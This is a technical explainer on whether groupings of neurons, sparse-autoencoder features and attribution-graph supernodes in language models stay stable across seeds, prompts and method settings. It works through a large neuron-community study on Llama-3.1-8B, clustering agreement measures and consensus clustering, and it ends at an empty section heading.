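# Whether functional clusters of neurons and features are stable across seeds and prompts

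## How neurons and features are grouped, and what it means for a group to be stable

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the components of a trained neural network produce its output. Researchers look for the parts of a network behind a given behaviour, such as choosing "are" over "is" after a plural noun. A single part rarely accounts for much of a behaviour, so they usually report a group, such as nine neurons, a set of learned features, or a subset of the network's connections. The group they find depends on the network, the random seeds, the prompts and the settings they chose. A group is stable to the extent that researchers find it again when one of these changes.

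### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each possible next token. Most current models are transformers, which are built in layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. A neuron is one unit of an MLP, and its activation is its numerical value at a given position. Each layer adds its outputs to a running vector, the residual stream, which later layers take as input.

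Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they are active in several unrelated contexts, which makes neurons less natural units to group than if each responded to one thing. A common explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another. If a network stores more features than that, some directions must overlap, and a readout of one feature also picks up part of the features it overlaps with. This does little harm when few features are active at once. Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, when features are at right angles to one another but their directions do not line up with the neurons.

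In both cases it makes sense to search for directions instead of neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) used the sparse autoencoder (SAE) for this purpose. An SAE is a small separate network that researchers train on activations recorded from the model. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of numbers z, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds x from that list. With the symbols simplified, the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, take as their baseline is

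z = ReLU(E(x − c) + b)  and  x̂ = Dz + c,

where E and D are matrices, b and c are constant offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of D is a direction in activation space, and the matching entry of z gives the amount of that direction to add. The columns together form the dictionary. A feature is one such direction, read as one concept. Shi and colleagues prefer the word "latent", because whether the SAE has found the model's own features is the very thing in doubt.

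Training minimises the reconstruction loss, ‖x − x̂‖², which is the squared distance between the activation and its copy. This loss alone does not encourage z to be sparse. An older method adds an L1 penalty, λ‖z‖₁, which is the sum of the absolute values in z times a weight λ that the researcher tunes. The penalty also pushes every active value below what it should be. TopK instead keeps the k largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher fixes the number of active features directly and the loss is the reconstruction loss alone. With either method, the researcher also chooses the size of the dictionary. An SAE with 32,768 columns supplies up to 32,768 features, regardless of how many the model has.

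### From single components to circuits

Activation patching is the standard way to test whether a component matters. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one component's activation with its saved value. If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", the component carries information about the landmark. Because the result always depends on how the two prompts differ, patching misses components that behave alike on both, such as those that detect that the text is English.

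Let M be the chosen measure of the output (the log-probability of "Rome", for example), a the component's activation and a′ its substitute. The exact effect of the patch is M(a′) − M(a), with all later layers recomputed. This takes a separate intervention for every component on every prompt, as *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) notes, and a large model has hundreds of thousands of neurons. Attribution patching therefore substitutes a straight-line estimate:

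M(a′) − M(a) ≈ (a′ − a) × ∂M/∂a.

One backward pass, the step that computes gradients during training, gives ∂M/∂a for every component at once. When the substitute is zero, the estimate becomes −a × ∂M/∂a, the negative of activation times gradient. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, use the absolute value of this product as a neuron's attribution score, with M as the log-probability of the model's most likely next token.

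Attribution scores can mislead because they use a linear approximation of a neuron's effect on the output. Suppose the output rises with the neuron's activation up to 1 and is flat above that. At an activation of 3 the gradient is zero, so the attribution score is zero, although setting the neuron to zero would remove its whole contribution. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, locate most of the error in the nonlinear parts of the network after the component, so inspecting the component alone will not reveal it. Lists of high-scoring neurons already contain this error before any grouping begins.

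A circuit is the oldest kind of grouping built from such scores. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, defines it as a subgraph of the model's computational graph. The nodes are MLP layers and parts of attention heads, and an edge connects one node to another that directly uses its output. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) starts at the output node, patches the incoming edges, keeps the important ones and repeats the search from the nodes where those edges begin. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) scores the edges with gradients instead. Other groupings built from similar scores include communities, which are neurons that often score highly on the same prompts, and supernodes, which are features merged because they play a similar role.

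Nearly all these methods end by applying a threshold to continuous scores to decide which edges belong to the circuit. An edge that scores just above the threshold in one run and just below it in the next therefore drops out of the circuit, although its score has hardly changed. Sun avoids the threshold by using "soft" circuits, which keep a number for every edge, and compares the rankings of edges instead of their membership.

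### Necessity, sufficiency and two kinds of stability

Researchers test a group by ablation, which means replacing the activations of components with a neutral value, such as zero, the component's average over a dataset, or its activation on another prompt. A group is necessary for a prediction if ablating it changes the output substantially. It is sufficient if ablating everything else in a specified part of the model leaves the output much the same.

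Shilov and colleagues measure necessity and sufficiency with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For the model's normal next-token probabilities p and the probabilities q after an ablation, this is the sum over all tokens t of p(t) log(p(t)/q(t)). It is zero when the two distributions are identical. Removing a necessary group gives a high divergence, while keeping only a sufficient group in the layers under test gives a low one. As a control, they also require that removing all the MLP neurons in those layers, including the group, damages the prediction, because a sufficiency score means little if the layers hardly contribute to the prediction.

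Necessity and sufficiency don't imply each other, which Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate with logic gates. If an output needs both A and B, each is necessary but not sufficient. If either A or B is enough, each is sufficient but not necessary, because the other can produce the output without it. This redundancy occurs in real transformers, where backup attention heads become active when an experimenter disables the heads that normally perform the task.

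In a network with redundant parts, one run of a method may return group A and another may return group B, where the two groups share no members but both pass the test of sufficiency. Structural stability, the extent to which the same members return, would then be zero, while functional stability, the extent to which the grouping has the same effect on the model's output, would be high. The reverse can also happen, when the same members have a strong effect on one set of prompts and almost none on another.

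*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) reports structural and functional stability separately. It compares circuits by the edges they share, and it also counts how often each circuit's answer differs from the full model's. Two circuits that each differ from the model on a fifth of the prompts get the same score on the second measure, even if they fail on different prompts. Comparing the circuits' outputs with each other on each prompt would be a stricter test of functional stability.

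### Five sources of variation

"The grouping changed when we ran it again" can describe at least five different experiments.

The model seed sets a language model's initial weights and often the order of its training text, so changing it produces a different network. If a group found in one network is missing from the other, the two may have learned different solutions, and the group can still accurately describe the network where it was found. Its absence does count against universality, the claim that separately trained models develop the same neurons, features or circuits. Neuron 512 in one model has no special relation to neuron 512 in the other, so researchers must pair neurons by what they do before they can compare the models.

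Changing the dictionary seed changes only the SAE's starting weights, so disagreement between runs cannot come from a difference in the model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, attribute it to the SAE's loss function, which has many local optima, meaning solutions that no small adjustment improves. The same activations can therefore be decomposed in several ways, and chance determines which one a run finds. Shi and colleagues point out that if two runs start from the same initial dictionary, they match perfectly before training begins, so a match at the end is not evidence that independent runs would converge.

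When only the clustering seed changes, even the attribution scores stay fixed. Community detection searches a graph for a division into densely connected groups, and common methods such as the Leiden algorithm visit the nodes in a random order set by the seed. If two seeds produce different groups, either several divisions of the graph are about equally good or the search stopped early. The difference is not evidence about the quality of the attribution scores. This check takes the least compute of the five because it doesn't require running the language model again.

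Changes across prompts are harder to interpret because they can be either noise or real differences in how the model works. Méloux and colleagues treat an importance score as an average over a limited sample, so a new sample of the same kind of prompt will shift it somewhat, and that shift is noise. But a model might use different components for different kinds of prompt, such as adding two-digit numbers and adding eight-digit numbers. Sun treats such differences as a fact about the model that is relevant to how well it generalises. In that case, a method that returned one circuit for both would be wrong. For an SAE, the training text plays the role of the prompts. It determines what the dictionary can learn, so a concept absent from the text will not get a column.

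The method's settings include the number of neurons kept per prompt, the threshold for an edge, the length of the dictionary, the substitute value in an ablation, and the resolution of the clustering, which controls group size. Some disagreements between settings are harmless. For example, a finer resolution may split a group for plural nouns into one for regular and one for irregular plurals, and both divisions can be correct. Other changes in settings change the question, as when a new substitute value sets up a new contrast. Disagreement is damaging when two equally defensible settings, used to answer the same question, produce groups that support different accounts of the behaviour.

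More data will resolve only some of these disagreements. Méloux and colleagues distinguish estimator noise, which better measurement can reduce, from non-identifiability, where several circuits fit equally well even with unlimited data. A single unstable result could come from either.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of overlap between two groups is the Jaccard index, the number of members they share divided by the number of distinct members across both. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical groups.

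Features from two SAEs need a different treatment, since no feature in one dictionary is literally a member of the other. The usual comparison is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Reordering a dictionary's features doesn't change its function, so Paulo and Belrose use the Hungarian algorithm to pair every feature with exactly one partner, making the average similarity as high as possible. A simpler alternative takes each feature's nearest neighbour in the other dictionary and allows several features to share one. Both methods choose from thousands of candidates, which raises the similarity expected by chance. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, but the best of 32,768 random candidates reaches about 0.15. The chance level for trained dictionaries is probably higher,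 because activations do not spread evenly over their space.

The adjusted Rand index compares two complete partitions, that is, two ways of dividing the same items so that each belongs to exactly one group. It works on pairs of items. In the notation of Warrens and van der Hoef (2019), in *Understanding partition comparison indices based on counting object pairs*, N is the number of all pairs, P and Q are the numbers of pairs that the two partitions place together, and T is the number that both place together. If membership were random and the group sizes fixed, T would average PQ/N. The index is

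(T − PQ/N) / ((P + Q)/2 − PQ/N).

It equals 1 for identical partitions and averages 0 under random membership, and it falls below 0 when agreement is worse than chance.

In this example, a method sorts twelve neurons, numbered 1 to 12, into three groups in each of two runs. Each cell in the table counts the neurons that a group from run 1 shares with a group from run 2.

| | Run 2: {1, 2, 3, 12} | Run 2: {4, 5, 6, 7} | Run 2: {8, 9, 10, 11} |
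|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1: {1, 2, 3, 4} | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Run 1: {5, 6, 7, 8} | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Run 1: {9, 10, 11, 12} | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Twelve neurons make 66 pairs, so N = 66. Each group of four contains six pairs, so P = Q = 18. Each cell with a 3 holds three pairs that stayed together, so T = 9. The chance value PQ/N is 324/66, or 4.91, and the adjusted Rand index is (9 − 4.91)/(18 − 4.91) = 0.31. Every group kept three of its four members, but each neuron that moved was separated from all three of the others in its old group, which lowers the index. The unadjusted Rand index also counts the 39 pairs that both runs keep apart, so it is 48/66 = 0.73, compared with an expected 0.60 for random groups of these sizes.

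The groups {1, 2, 3, 4} and {1, 2, 3, 12} share three neurons out of five distinct ones, a Jaccard index of 0.6. The chance level can be found by holding the run 1 group fixed and drawing four of the twelve neurons at random. Of the 495 possible draws, 70 share no neuron with the fixed group, 224 share one, 168 share two, 32 share three and one shares all four. The Jaccard index averages 0.22 and is at least 0.6 in 33 draws, or one in fifteen. This calculation assumes that the pair was chosen in advance, but researchers often compare a group with the most similar group from the other run. With three random groups of four to choose from, the best Jaccard index averages 0.39 and is at least 0.6 one time in five.

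Warrens and van der Hoef show that large groups dominate the adjusted Rand index, because the number of pairs in a group grows with the square of its size. One group of 100 neurons contains 4,950 pairs, as many as 110 groups of ten. If a method leaves most neurons unassigned and the analyst puts them all in one leftover group, the index mainly reflects that group. The standard correction for chance keeps group sizes fixed and shuffles only the members. Gates and Ahn (2017), in *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity*, object that many algorithms return groups of different sizes from run to run. Warrens and van der Hoef also use "Jaccard" for an index that counts pairs, T/(P + Q − T). For the two runs in the table, this index is 0.33, which is a different quantity from the 0.6 for a single pair of groups.

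Small groups of neurons drawn at random from a large model rarely overlap. Two random groups of ten from the 14,336 neurons in one MLP layer of Llama-3.1-8B share 0.007 neurons on average, so almost any overlap exceeds chance. This baseline is too easy to beat because some neurons score highly on many prompts. Shilov and colleagues note that such neurons often co-occur even without a specific relationship. Two runs can therefore return the same neurons just because those neurons often score highly. A fairer baseline would draw each neuron in proportion to how often it scores highly.

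## Neuron communities found from ten million prompts

Shilov and colleagues recorded which neurons mattered in Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's open-weight, eight-billion-parameter model, on each of ten million prompts. They then searched for groups of neurons that repeatedly mattered together, without deciding in advance which behaviours the groups should explain. Most earlier work on neuron circuits started from a behaviour chosen by the researcher, such as subject–verb agreement, and a small set of prompts that exercise it. Shilov and colleagues' search yielded thousands of communities, which they tested on another ten million prompts that were not used to find them.

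### From prompts to communities

Half of the prompts came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and a quarter each from English Wikipedia and FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages. The researchers added about 500,000 prompts aimed at behaviours they expected to depend on few neurons, including grammar in other languages, code and quiz answers. For every prompt, they computed each neuron's attribution score, the size of its activation times its gradient, at the last token only. They then kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers, leaving out the last two layers because importance there seemed to be spread over more neurons. At most 150 of 430,080 neurons therefore represent each prompt. A neuron that ranks sixth in its layer is left out even if it scores higher than every neuron in another layer.

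The authors checked the scores against neurons in layer 18 that other researchers had already linked to arithmetic by a different method. The 40 highest-scoring neurons in that layer included 17 of the 28 known neurons for addition problems and 14 of the 15 for questions about weekdays.

The next step is to build a graph whose nodes are neurons. Each edge is weighted by a z-score, which measures how far the number of prompts two neurons share exceeds what their separate frequencies would predict. The graph includes an edge only if the z-score is at least 8 and the neurons share at least five prompts. An average neuron makes the top five in its layer on 5/14,336 of the prompts, or about 3,500 in ten million. Two unrelated neurons with this frequency would share about 1.2 prompts. If z is (observed − expected)/√expected, the usual approximation for rare events, then 11 shared prompts give a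 z-score of nearly 9 and 284 give one of 256.

To divide the graph, the authors used the Leiden algorithm, which searches for the partition with the highest value of a chosen quality score. Their score was the Constant Potts Model (CPM), which Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, write as

H = Σ [e − γ n(n − 1)/2].

The sum runs over communities, e is the total weight of the edges inside a community, n is its number of nodes, and γ is the resolution. Since n(n − 1)/2 is the number of pairs in the community, a community adds to the score only if its average weight per pair, counting missing edges as zero, is above γ. The weights are z-scores, so two average neurons must share about 37 prompts to reach γ = 32, and about 1,130 to reach γ = 1,024. Higher resolutions give smaller, tighter communities. No single resolution suited every behaviour, so Shilov and colleagues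 ran the algorithm at six (32, 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024) and pooled the communities. They set aside 17 "always-on" neurons, which ranked in the top five on more than a fifth of all prompts, and discarded communities of more than 128 neurons.

Leiden starts with each neuron in its own community. It queues the neurons in random order and moves each one to whichever community raises the score most. When a neuron moves, its neighbours outside the new community rejoin the queue. Once the queue is empty, the algorithm splits the communities into well-connected parts, again with some randomness, then treats each part as a single node and repeats the process. No known method finds the best partition of a large graph in reasonable time, so Leiden returns a good partition that may depend on the clustering seed.

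### Three tests by ablation

A high z-score shows only that neurons tend to score highly together. To find out whether a community matters for a prediction, the authors ran their tests of necessity and sufficiency, setting activations to zero at the last token. On a given prompt and set of layers, a community passes if the KL divergence is

- at least 0.7 without the community;
- at least 0.7 with only the always-on neurons left in those layers;
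- at most 0.2 with only the community and the always-on neurons left.

For a model that was certain of its next token, a divergence of 0.7 means that the token's probability has fallen to about one half, and 0.2 means that it has fallen to 0.82. A community could pass on any unbroken run in the ordered list of layers it occupies, so a community spread over nine layers had 45 chances to pass on each prompt. A pass is therefore a partial explanation, which covers the contribution of certain layers to the prediction and leaves the attention heads and the other layers unchanged.

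### Six neurons for the word after "an"

The most closely studied community promotes words that begin with a vowel after the article "an". It passes the tests on 20,339 held-out prompts, 99.7% of which end in "an". This shows that the community is specific to the article, but not how often it matters when the article occurs. A further experiment measured this by intervening on the community's six neurons, in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14, on 8,000 random prompts ending in "an", whether or not the community passed the tests on them.

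With the six neurons removed, the median KL divergence was 4.99, and the probability of the model's preferred word changed by 0.42 on average, from a mean starting value of 0.57. Removing six random neurons had almost no effect. Keeping only the six and four always-on neurons, out of the 86,016 MLP neurons in those layers, gave a median divergence of just 0.053. Removing the six had little effect on some prompts, such as "to give you an", where the stock phrase probably determines the next word without them. Oddly, removing all the MLP neurons in the six layers except the always-on ones caused a smaller divergence (a median of 3.15) than removing the six alone. One possible reason is that some of the other neurons promote words that don't fit after "an", and the six normally outweigh them.

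The next experiment used 100 prompts on which the community passes. It again removed the other MLP neurons in the six layers, and it tested all 64 combinations of keeping or removing the community's six neurons. Each of the six is in a different layer, so its layer number identifies it.

| Community neurons kept | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
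| Layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| All except layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Layer 14 only | 0.68 |
| All except layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The layer 14 neuron has by far the strongest effect when it acts alone, but the other five still work without it. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting, in which the neurons contribute unequally but can partly replace one another.

This redundancy makes the exact membership of a community hard to determine. If two runs of the method each missed a different one of the six neurons, the two groups would have a Jaccard index of 0.67, and the table would give no reason to prefer either. Smaller groups can preserve most of the effect without sharing any neurons. The neurons in layers 5 and 12 keep the divergence at about 0.2, and pairing the layer 14 neuron with the one in layer 2 or layer 13 keeps it below 0.5 in at least one of the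 two cases. Losing the effect completely gives a divergence of 4.56.

The necessity test limits how much a group can leave out. The pair in layers 5 and 14 is sufficient by itself, but a run that returned only that pair might fail the test, because the remaining four neurons could compensate for its removal. The damage from removing the pair is 0.65, just under the threshold of 0.7, and rises to 2.20 when the layer 12 neuron is removed as well. (These figures are only a guide, because they come from runs without the other MLP neurons, which the necessity test leaves in place.) The tests are much weaker at excluding superfluous neurons. Adding a neuron with no influence on the prediction doesn't change the effect of removing the group or of keeping it, so only the limit of 128 restricts such additions.

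Other communities are less redundant. In one that copies a name from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron in layer 23 raises the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. A rerun that lost this neuron would also lose the function, so the neuron's membership is much better established than that of any neuron in the "an" community.

### Coverage of new prompts

Shilov and colleagues measure the coverage of the whole collection, which is the share of prompts on which at least one community passes all three tests. Coverage of held-out prompts is 10.3% if a community must pass in only one layer, 8.7% if it must pass in at least four, and 3.3% if it must pass in at least twelve. Communities of at most 16 neurons cover 6.7% of prompts when passing in one layer is enough.

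Coverage is nearly the same on the prompts that produced the communities (10.21%) as on the held-out prompts (10.28%). This is good evidence that the communities function stably across prompts, because the held-out text had no influence on their membership. However, the held-out prompts come from the same mix of sources, and similar totals could hide communities that do better on one set and worse on the other. The random sample of "an" prompts is stronger evidence for that one community, because it includes the cases where the community fails.

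With so many groups and layer sets tried, even badly chosen groups would cover some prompts. A separate comparison at the scale of one million prompts estimated how many. The control took the communities that explained at least one prompt and shuffled their neurons between communities within each layer. Every community kept its size and its layers, and every neuron appeared in as many communities as before. The first 10,000 real communities, ranked by how many new prompts each one added, covered 9.94% of prompts, while the shuffled ones covered 2.91%. Both sets contain the same neurons, so the gap shows that the grouping matters. But the shuffled coverage is nearly three tenths of the real coverage, so explaining a single prompt is weak evidence for a particular community.

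### Would the same communities come back?

All these tests hold the communities fixed and vary the prompts. Shilov and colleagues do not report rerunning the discovery step on another corpus or with another clustering seed, and they do not measure how many members two sets of communities share. They say that discovery is sensitive to the resolution and to the data used to build the graph, but they do not quantify the effect of the data.

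The coverage figures give indirect evidence that different resolutions produce different communities. The best single resolution, 256, covers 5.74% of held-out prompts, and all six together cover 10.28%, so 44% of the covered prompts depend on communities that are absent at 256. The best pair of resolutions, 128 and 512, covers 8.13% and does not include 256. Adding eight more resolutions raises the total only to 10.37%. Repeating the choice of the best six on the training prompts gave the same six values, so the useful range of resolutions is stable even though the communities differ within it.

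The comparison at one million prompts comes close to a rerun, because it produced a separate set of communities from each of eight ways of scoring neurons. Three of the alternatives multiply activation by gradient in slightly different forms, and their communities cover between 8.74% and 9.04% of prompts, close to the main score's 9.94%. The four scores could be producing largely the same communities, or different ones that cover about as many prompts, which is plausible when members are redundant. Counting shared members would distinguish the two cases, but the paper compares only coverage.

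Sampling alone should cause some change from one corpus to another. If two average neurons share 284 prompts in one corpus, that count has a standard error of about 17, which moves their z-score of 256 by about 15 in either direction. Z-scores also grow with the square root of the number of prompts if the proportions stay the same, so γ = 256 on ten million prompts is about as strict as γ = 81 on one million. Anyone repeating the analysis on a smaller corpus would have to lower the resolution γ before counting any disagreement against the method.

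A different kind of text would also change the communities for reasons other than noise. A language model classified 5,281 communities found at γ = 256 and assigned 42.3% of them to common phrases such as "each other". If a phrase were rare in the new text, its neurons would share few prompts and might not form a community, although they would still be in the model. Grammar accounts for only 2.9% of the communities but 15.3% of the prompts that the classified communities cover, so grammar communities probably depend less on the choice of text.

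An experimenter could test stability fairly by splitting the ten million prompts at random into two halves and finding communities in each. They would match every community from one half with the most similar community from the other and check whether the two overlap more than shuffled communities do. They would then ablate each on the same prompts and compare the effects. Given the subset results for "an", it would not be surprising if matched communities overlapped moderately but had nearly identical effects.

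### Near-equal partitions of one graph

One graph can have many partitions with almost the same score, so a new clustering seed may return a different one. *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* (Good, de Montjoye and Clauset, 2009) studied modularity, a score that compares the edges inside each community with the number expected in a random graph. If a network consists of k loosely connected groups of similar size, merging two of them lowers modularity by at most 2/k². For 20 groups the loss is at most 0.005, while a strongly modular network scores close to 1. There are at least 2^(k−1) ways of making such mergers, or 524,288 for 20 groups.

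These high-scoring partitions can differ even in their largest modules. In a bacterium's metabolic network of 482 nodes, Good and colleagues kept the nine largest modules of each high-scoring partition and merged the rest into one group. The average distance between the partitions fell by only 0.05%. Merging would have removed most of that distance if the partitions had differed mainly in their small modules.

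Good and colleagues expect other quality scores to behave similarly, but their calculation does not carry over directly to the CPM. Merging two communities lowers modularity by less as the network grows. In contrast, merging communities of n₁ and n₂ nodes reduces the CPM score by γn₁n₂ minus the weight of the edges between them, regardless of the rest of the graph. At γ = 256, merging two unconnected communities of six neurons lowers the score by 9,216, so the merged and unmerged partitions are far from tied. Near-ties occur when the density of connections between two groups, or between a neuron and a group, is close to γ.

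Suppose a neuron has z-scores totaling 1,400 with the four members of community A and 1,910 with the six members of community B. At γ = 256, joining A adds 1,400 − 4 × 256 = 376 to the score, and joining B adds 1,910 − 6 × 256 = 374. The neuron goes to A by a margin of 2, although each of the ten z-scores has a sampling error of around 17. A neuron that takes part in two mechanisms could easily be in this position, because Leiden assigns each neuron to only one community at any given resolution.

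Local ambiguities of this kind multiply the number of optimal partitions. Traag, Van Dooren and Nesterov (2011), in *Narrow scope for resolution-limit-free community detection*, proved that if some communities in an optimal CPM partition can be rearranged among themselves equally well, the whole partition remains optimal after the rearrangement. If ten separate groups of communities each have two equally good arrangements, there are therefore 2¹⁰, or 1,024, optimal partitions. Any two of these agree everywhere outside those ten groups, so most communities can be stable even when many partitions are tied.

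Morea (2026), in *Constrained Enumeration Reveals Hidden Optima and Precision-Dependent Degeneracy in Modularity-Based Community Detection*, found this pattern in two artificial networks and in a network of European research collaborations. Most nodes stayed grouped with the same nodes in all the high-scoring partitions, while a small "fuzzy" set moved between communities. Testing the possible assignments of the fuzzy nodes revealed partitions that many random restarts had missed, some with higher scores. Rounding the edge weights to two decimals instead of three changed which partitions tied for the highest score.

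How much the seed matters varies widely with the graph. In *Probabilistic linkage with graphs*, Lauren, White and colleagues (2026) used Leiden to decide which administrative records belong to the same person. With the CPM, 99.3% of clusters were identical in all five runs. One person's records tend to form a small, dense cluster with few outside links, so the grouping is rarely ambiguous. In cell data, *Benchmarking computational methods for single-cell chromatin data analysis* found that agreement between five seeds depended on the dataset, the method and the resolution. In simple datasets, raising the resolution tended to reduce agreement, because the algorithm began to split real groups at random. Shilov and colleagues search up to a resolution of 1,024, so some of their smallest communities might be splits of this sort. For example, a high resolution could divide the "an" community in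 several ways, because its neurons can substitute for one another.

### Consensus clustering

The standard remedy for this instability is to combine many runs. *Community detection in networks* (2016) describes the procedure. The analyst runs the algorithm repeatedly and records, for each pair of nodes, the fraction of runs that put them in the same community. Fractions below a threshold are dropped, and the rest become the edge weights of a new graph. The analyst repeats the process on this graph until every run returns the same partition.

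A full table of pairs would be impractical for 430,080 neurons, which form more than 92 billion pairs. *Fast consensus clustering in complex networks* (Tandon, Albeshri and colleagues, 2019) computes fractions only for the edges of the original graph and a comparable number of extra pairs. *FastEnsemble* (Tabatabaee, Wedell and colleagues, 2024) uses only the original edges and ten runs by default. It works with Leiden and the CPM on networks of more than three million nodes, so the neuron graph should not be too large for it.

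*Mapping Gene Expression to an Interpretable Semantic Space* gives an example of a thorough stability check. The researchers clustered 121,894 lung cells with 1,000 seeds at every setting and chose a setting partly by how well the seeds agreed. At that setting, 983 of the 1,000 runs found six clusters. Each cell was assigned to the cluster with the most votes from those runs, and the share of votes measured confidence in the assignment. Reporting similar shares for neurons, rather than only a list of members, would separate the firm members of a community from the doubtful ones.

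Agreement between runs also needs to be compared with the level expected by chance. *Robust Detection of Dynamic Community Structure in Networks* (2012) reports that in one brain network, two nodes could share a community in about 30 of 100 partitions by chance. For communities of ten neurons in a graph of several hundred thousand, chance agreement would be close to zero.

A consensus partition can also be misleading. *Exploring the solution landscape enables more reliable network community detection* (2019) warns that merging good but incompatible partitions may produce one that represents none of them well. A neuron with two roles may be most accurately described as belonging to two communities, with about half the votes for each. The outcome also depends on the threshold and the number of runs. *Consensus clustering in complex networks* (2012) found that consensus partitions became steadily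 more stable as the number of runs increased. That stability comes partly from the averaging, so it is weak evidence that the groups are real.

Most importantly, runs that differ only in the clustering seed share one graph, including any quirks of the prompt sample used to build it. The analyst could rebuild the graph from a new sample of prompts before each run and compute the same fractions. If neurons stayed together across seeds but separated across samples, that would suggest the instability comes from the prompts rather than the clustering algorithm.

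## Supernodes in attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how a model arrived at its output, usually on a single prompt. Researchers have mostly grouped the nodes of these graphs into supernodes by hand, unlike the neuron communities described above, which an algorithm produced. Grouping by hand can take one to two hours per graph, and several teams have now automated it. Removing or amplifying the automated groups often has a clear effect on the model's answer, but there is much less evidence on whether a second run would produce groups with the same members.

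### Why researchers merge nodes

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) builds its graphs with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE trained to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs. Each transcoder feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs from that layer onwards. For a given prompt, the method replaces the MLPs with the transcoder, adds back the transcoder's errors, and holds the attention patterns fixed. A feature's value before its activation function is then the sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The nodes are the active features, the prompt tokens, the transcoder's errors and the candidate next tokens. An edge's weight is the activation of its source multiplied by the strength of the connection.

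The attribution graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth, but the graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. The researchers therefore merge nodes that play a similar role into supernodes. In one example, the model has to complete the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group". Three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the initial D matters for the acronym, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes, so the researchers treat them as one. On a prompt about digital cameras, it might make sense to keep them separate.

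Ameisen and colleagues say their grouping strategy depends on the analysis. They sometimes merge features that are active in similar contexts and sometimes features with similar connections or similar effects on the output. One feature in their "Michael Jordan" group responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to the name. They tried clustering features automatically, by their directions and by their connections in the graph, but no method could produce all the groups they needed. Supernodes grouped this way should change when the question in the prompt changes. A fair test of stability would compare two groupings of the same graph, or graphs from prompts with the same kind of question.

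### Attribution profiles

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the grouping of MLP neurons, using many related prompts at once. The prompts in its main dataset ask Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing a given city. On each prompt, ADAG scores every neuron by its contribution to the five highest logits (the model's raw scores for possible next tokens). It discards neurons that contribute less than 0.5% of the total.

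Each remaining neuron has an attribution profile, which consists of two lists of numbers per prompt. Its input attribution records how much of the neuron's activation comes from each token of the prompt. Its output contribution records how much the neuron raises or lowers each candidate next token. For a neuron with activation m, an input token with embedding x and a candidate with logit y, the entries are

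x · ∂m/∂x  and  m × ∂y/∂m.

Researchers more often judge a neuron's role from the text around the token where it is most active. Arora and colleagues found that the eight preceding tokens explain a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers, so a profile that covers the whole prompt contains information that such excerpts lack.

To compare two neurons on a prompt, the method computes the cosine similarity a of their input attributions and the cosine similarity c of their output contributions. If both are positive, the combined similarity is their harmonic mean, 2ac/(a + c), which is closer to the smaller value than the ordinary mean is. Otherwise it is zero, so two neurons that respond to the same word but push the answer in opposite directions count as unrelated. The method then averages the combined similarity over the prompts on which both neurons survived pruning.

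Suppose two neurons have similarities of 0.8 and 0.6 on one prompt, and 0.8 and −0.2 on another. The first prompt gives 2 × 0.8 × 0.6/1.4 = 0.69 and the second gives 0, so the average is 0.34. Without the second prompt, the similarity doubles to 0.69. The second prompt could be excluded because the researcher left it out of the dataset, or because one neuron's contribution there fell from 0.51% to 0.49%. The average also doesn't reflect how many prompts it covers, so a pair that appears together on one prompt can get the same similarity as a pair that behaves consistently on forty.

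Spectral clustering groups neurons by these similarities. It computes k eigenvectors of a matrix built from the similarities, which give each neuron k coordinates and place similar neurons close together. The k-means algorithm then divides the points into k groups by assigning each point to the nearest group centre, recomputing the centres and repeating. K-means normally starts from random centres, so the clustering seed can affect the result. Arora and colleagues choose k by hand, using 64 for the capitals dataset and 256 for a dataset of two-digit additions.

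The choice of k affects how one would interpret the behaviour from the groups. In earlier work on the Dallas question, researchers made separate supernodes by hand for "Dallas" and "Texas", which correspond to the steps of identifying the state and recalling its capital. ADAG returns one group named "Dallas Texas". Its 64 groups must cover cities across the United States, which leaves room for roughly one group per state and a few general ones, so k may simply have been too small to separate the two steps. Arora and colleagues used the handmade groups to test their automatic descriptions, but did not count how many neurons those groups share with ADAG's groups.

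### How clear the boundaries are

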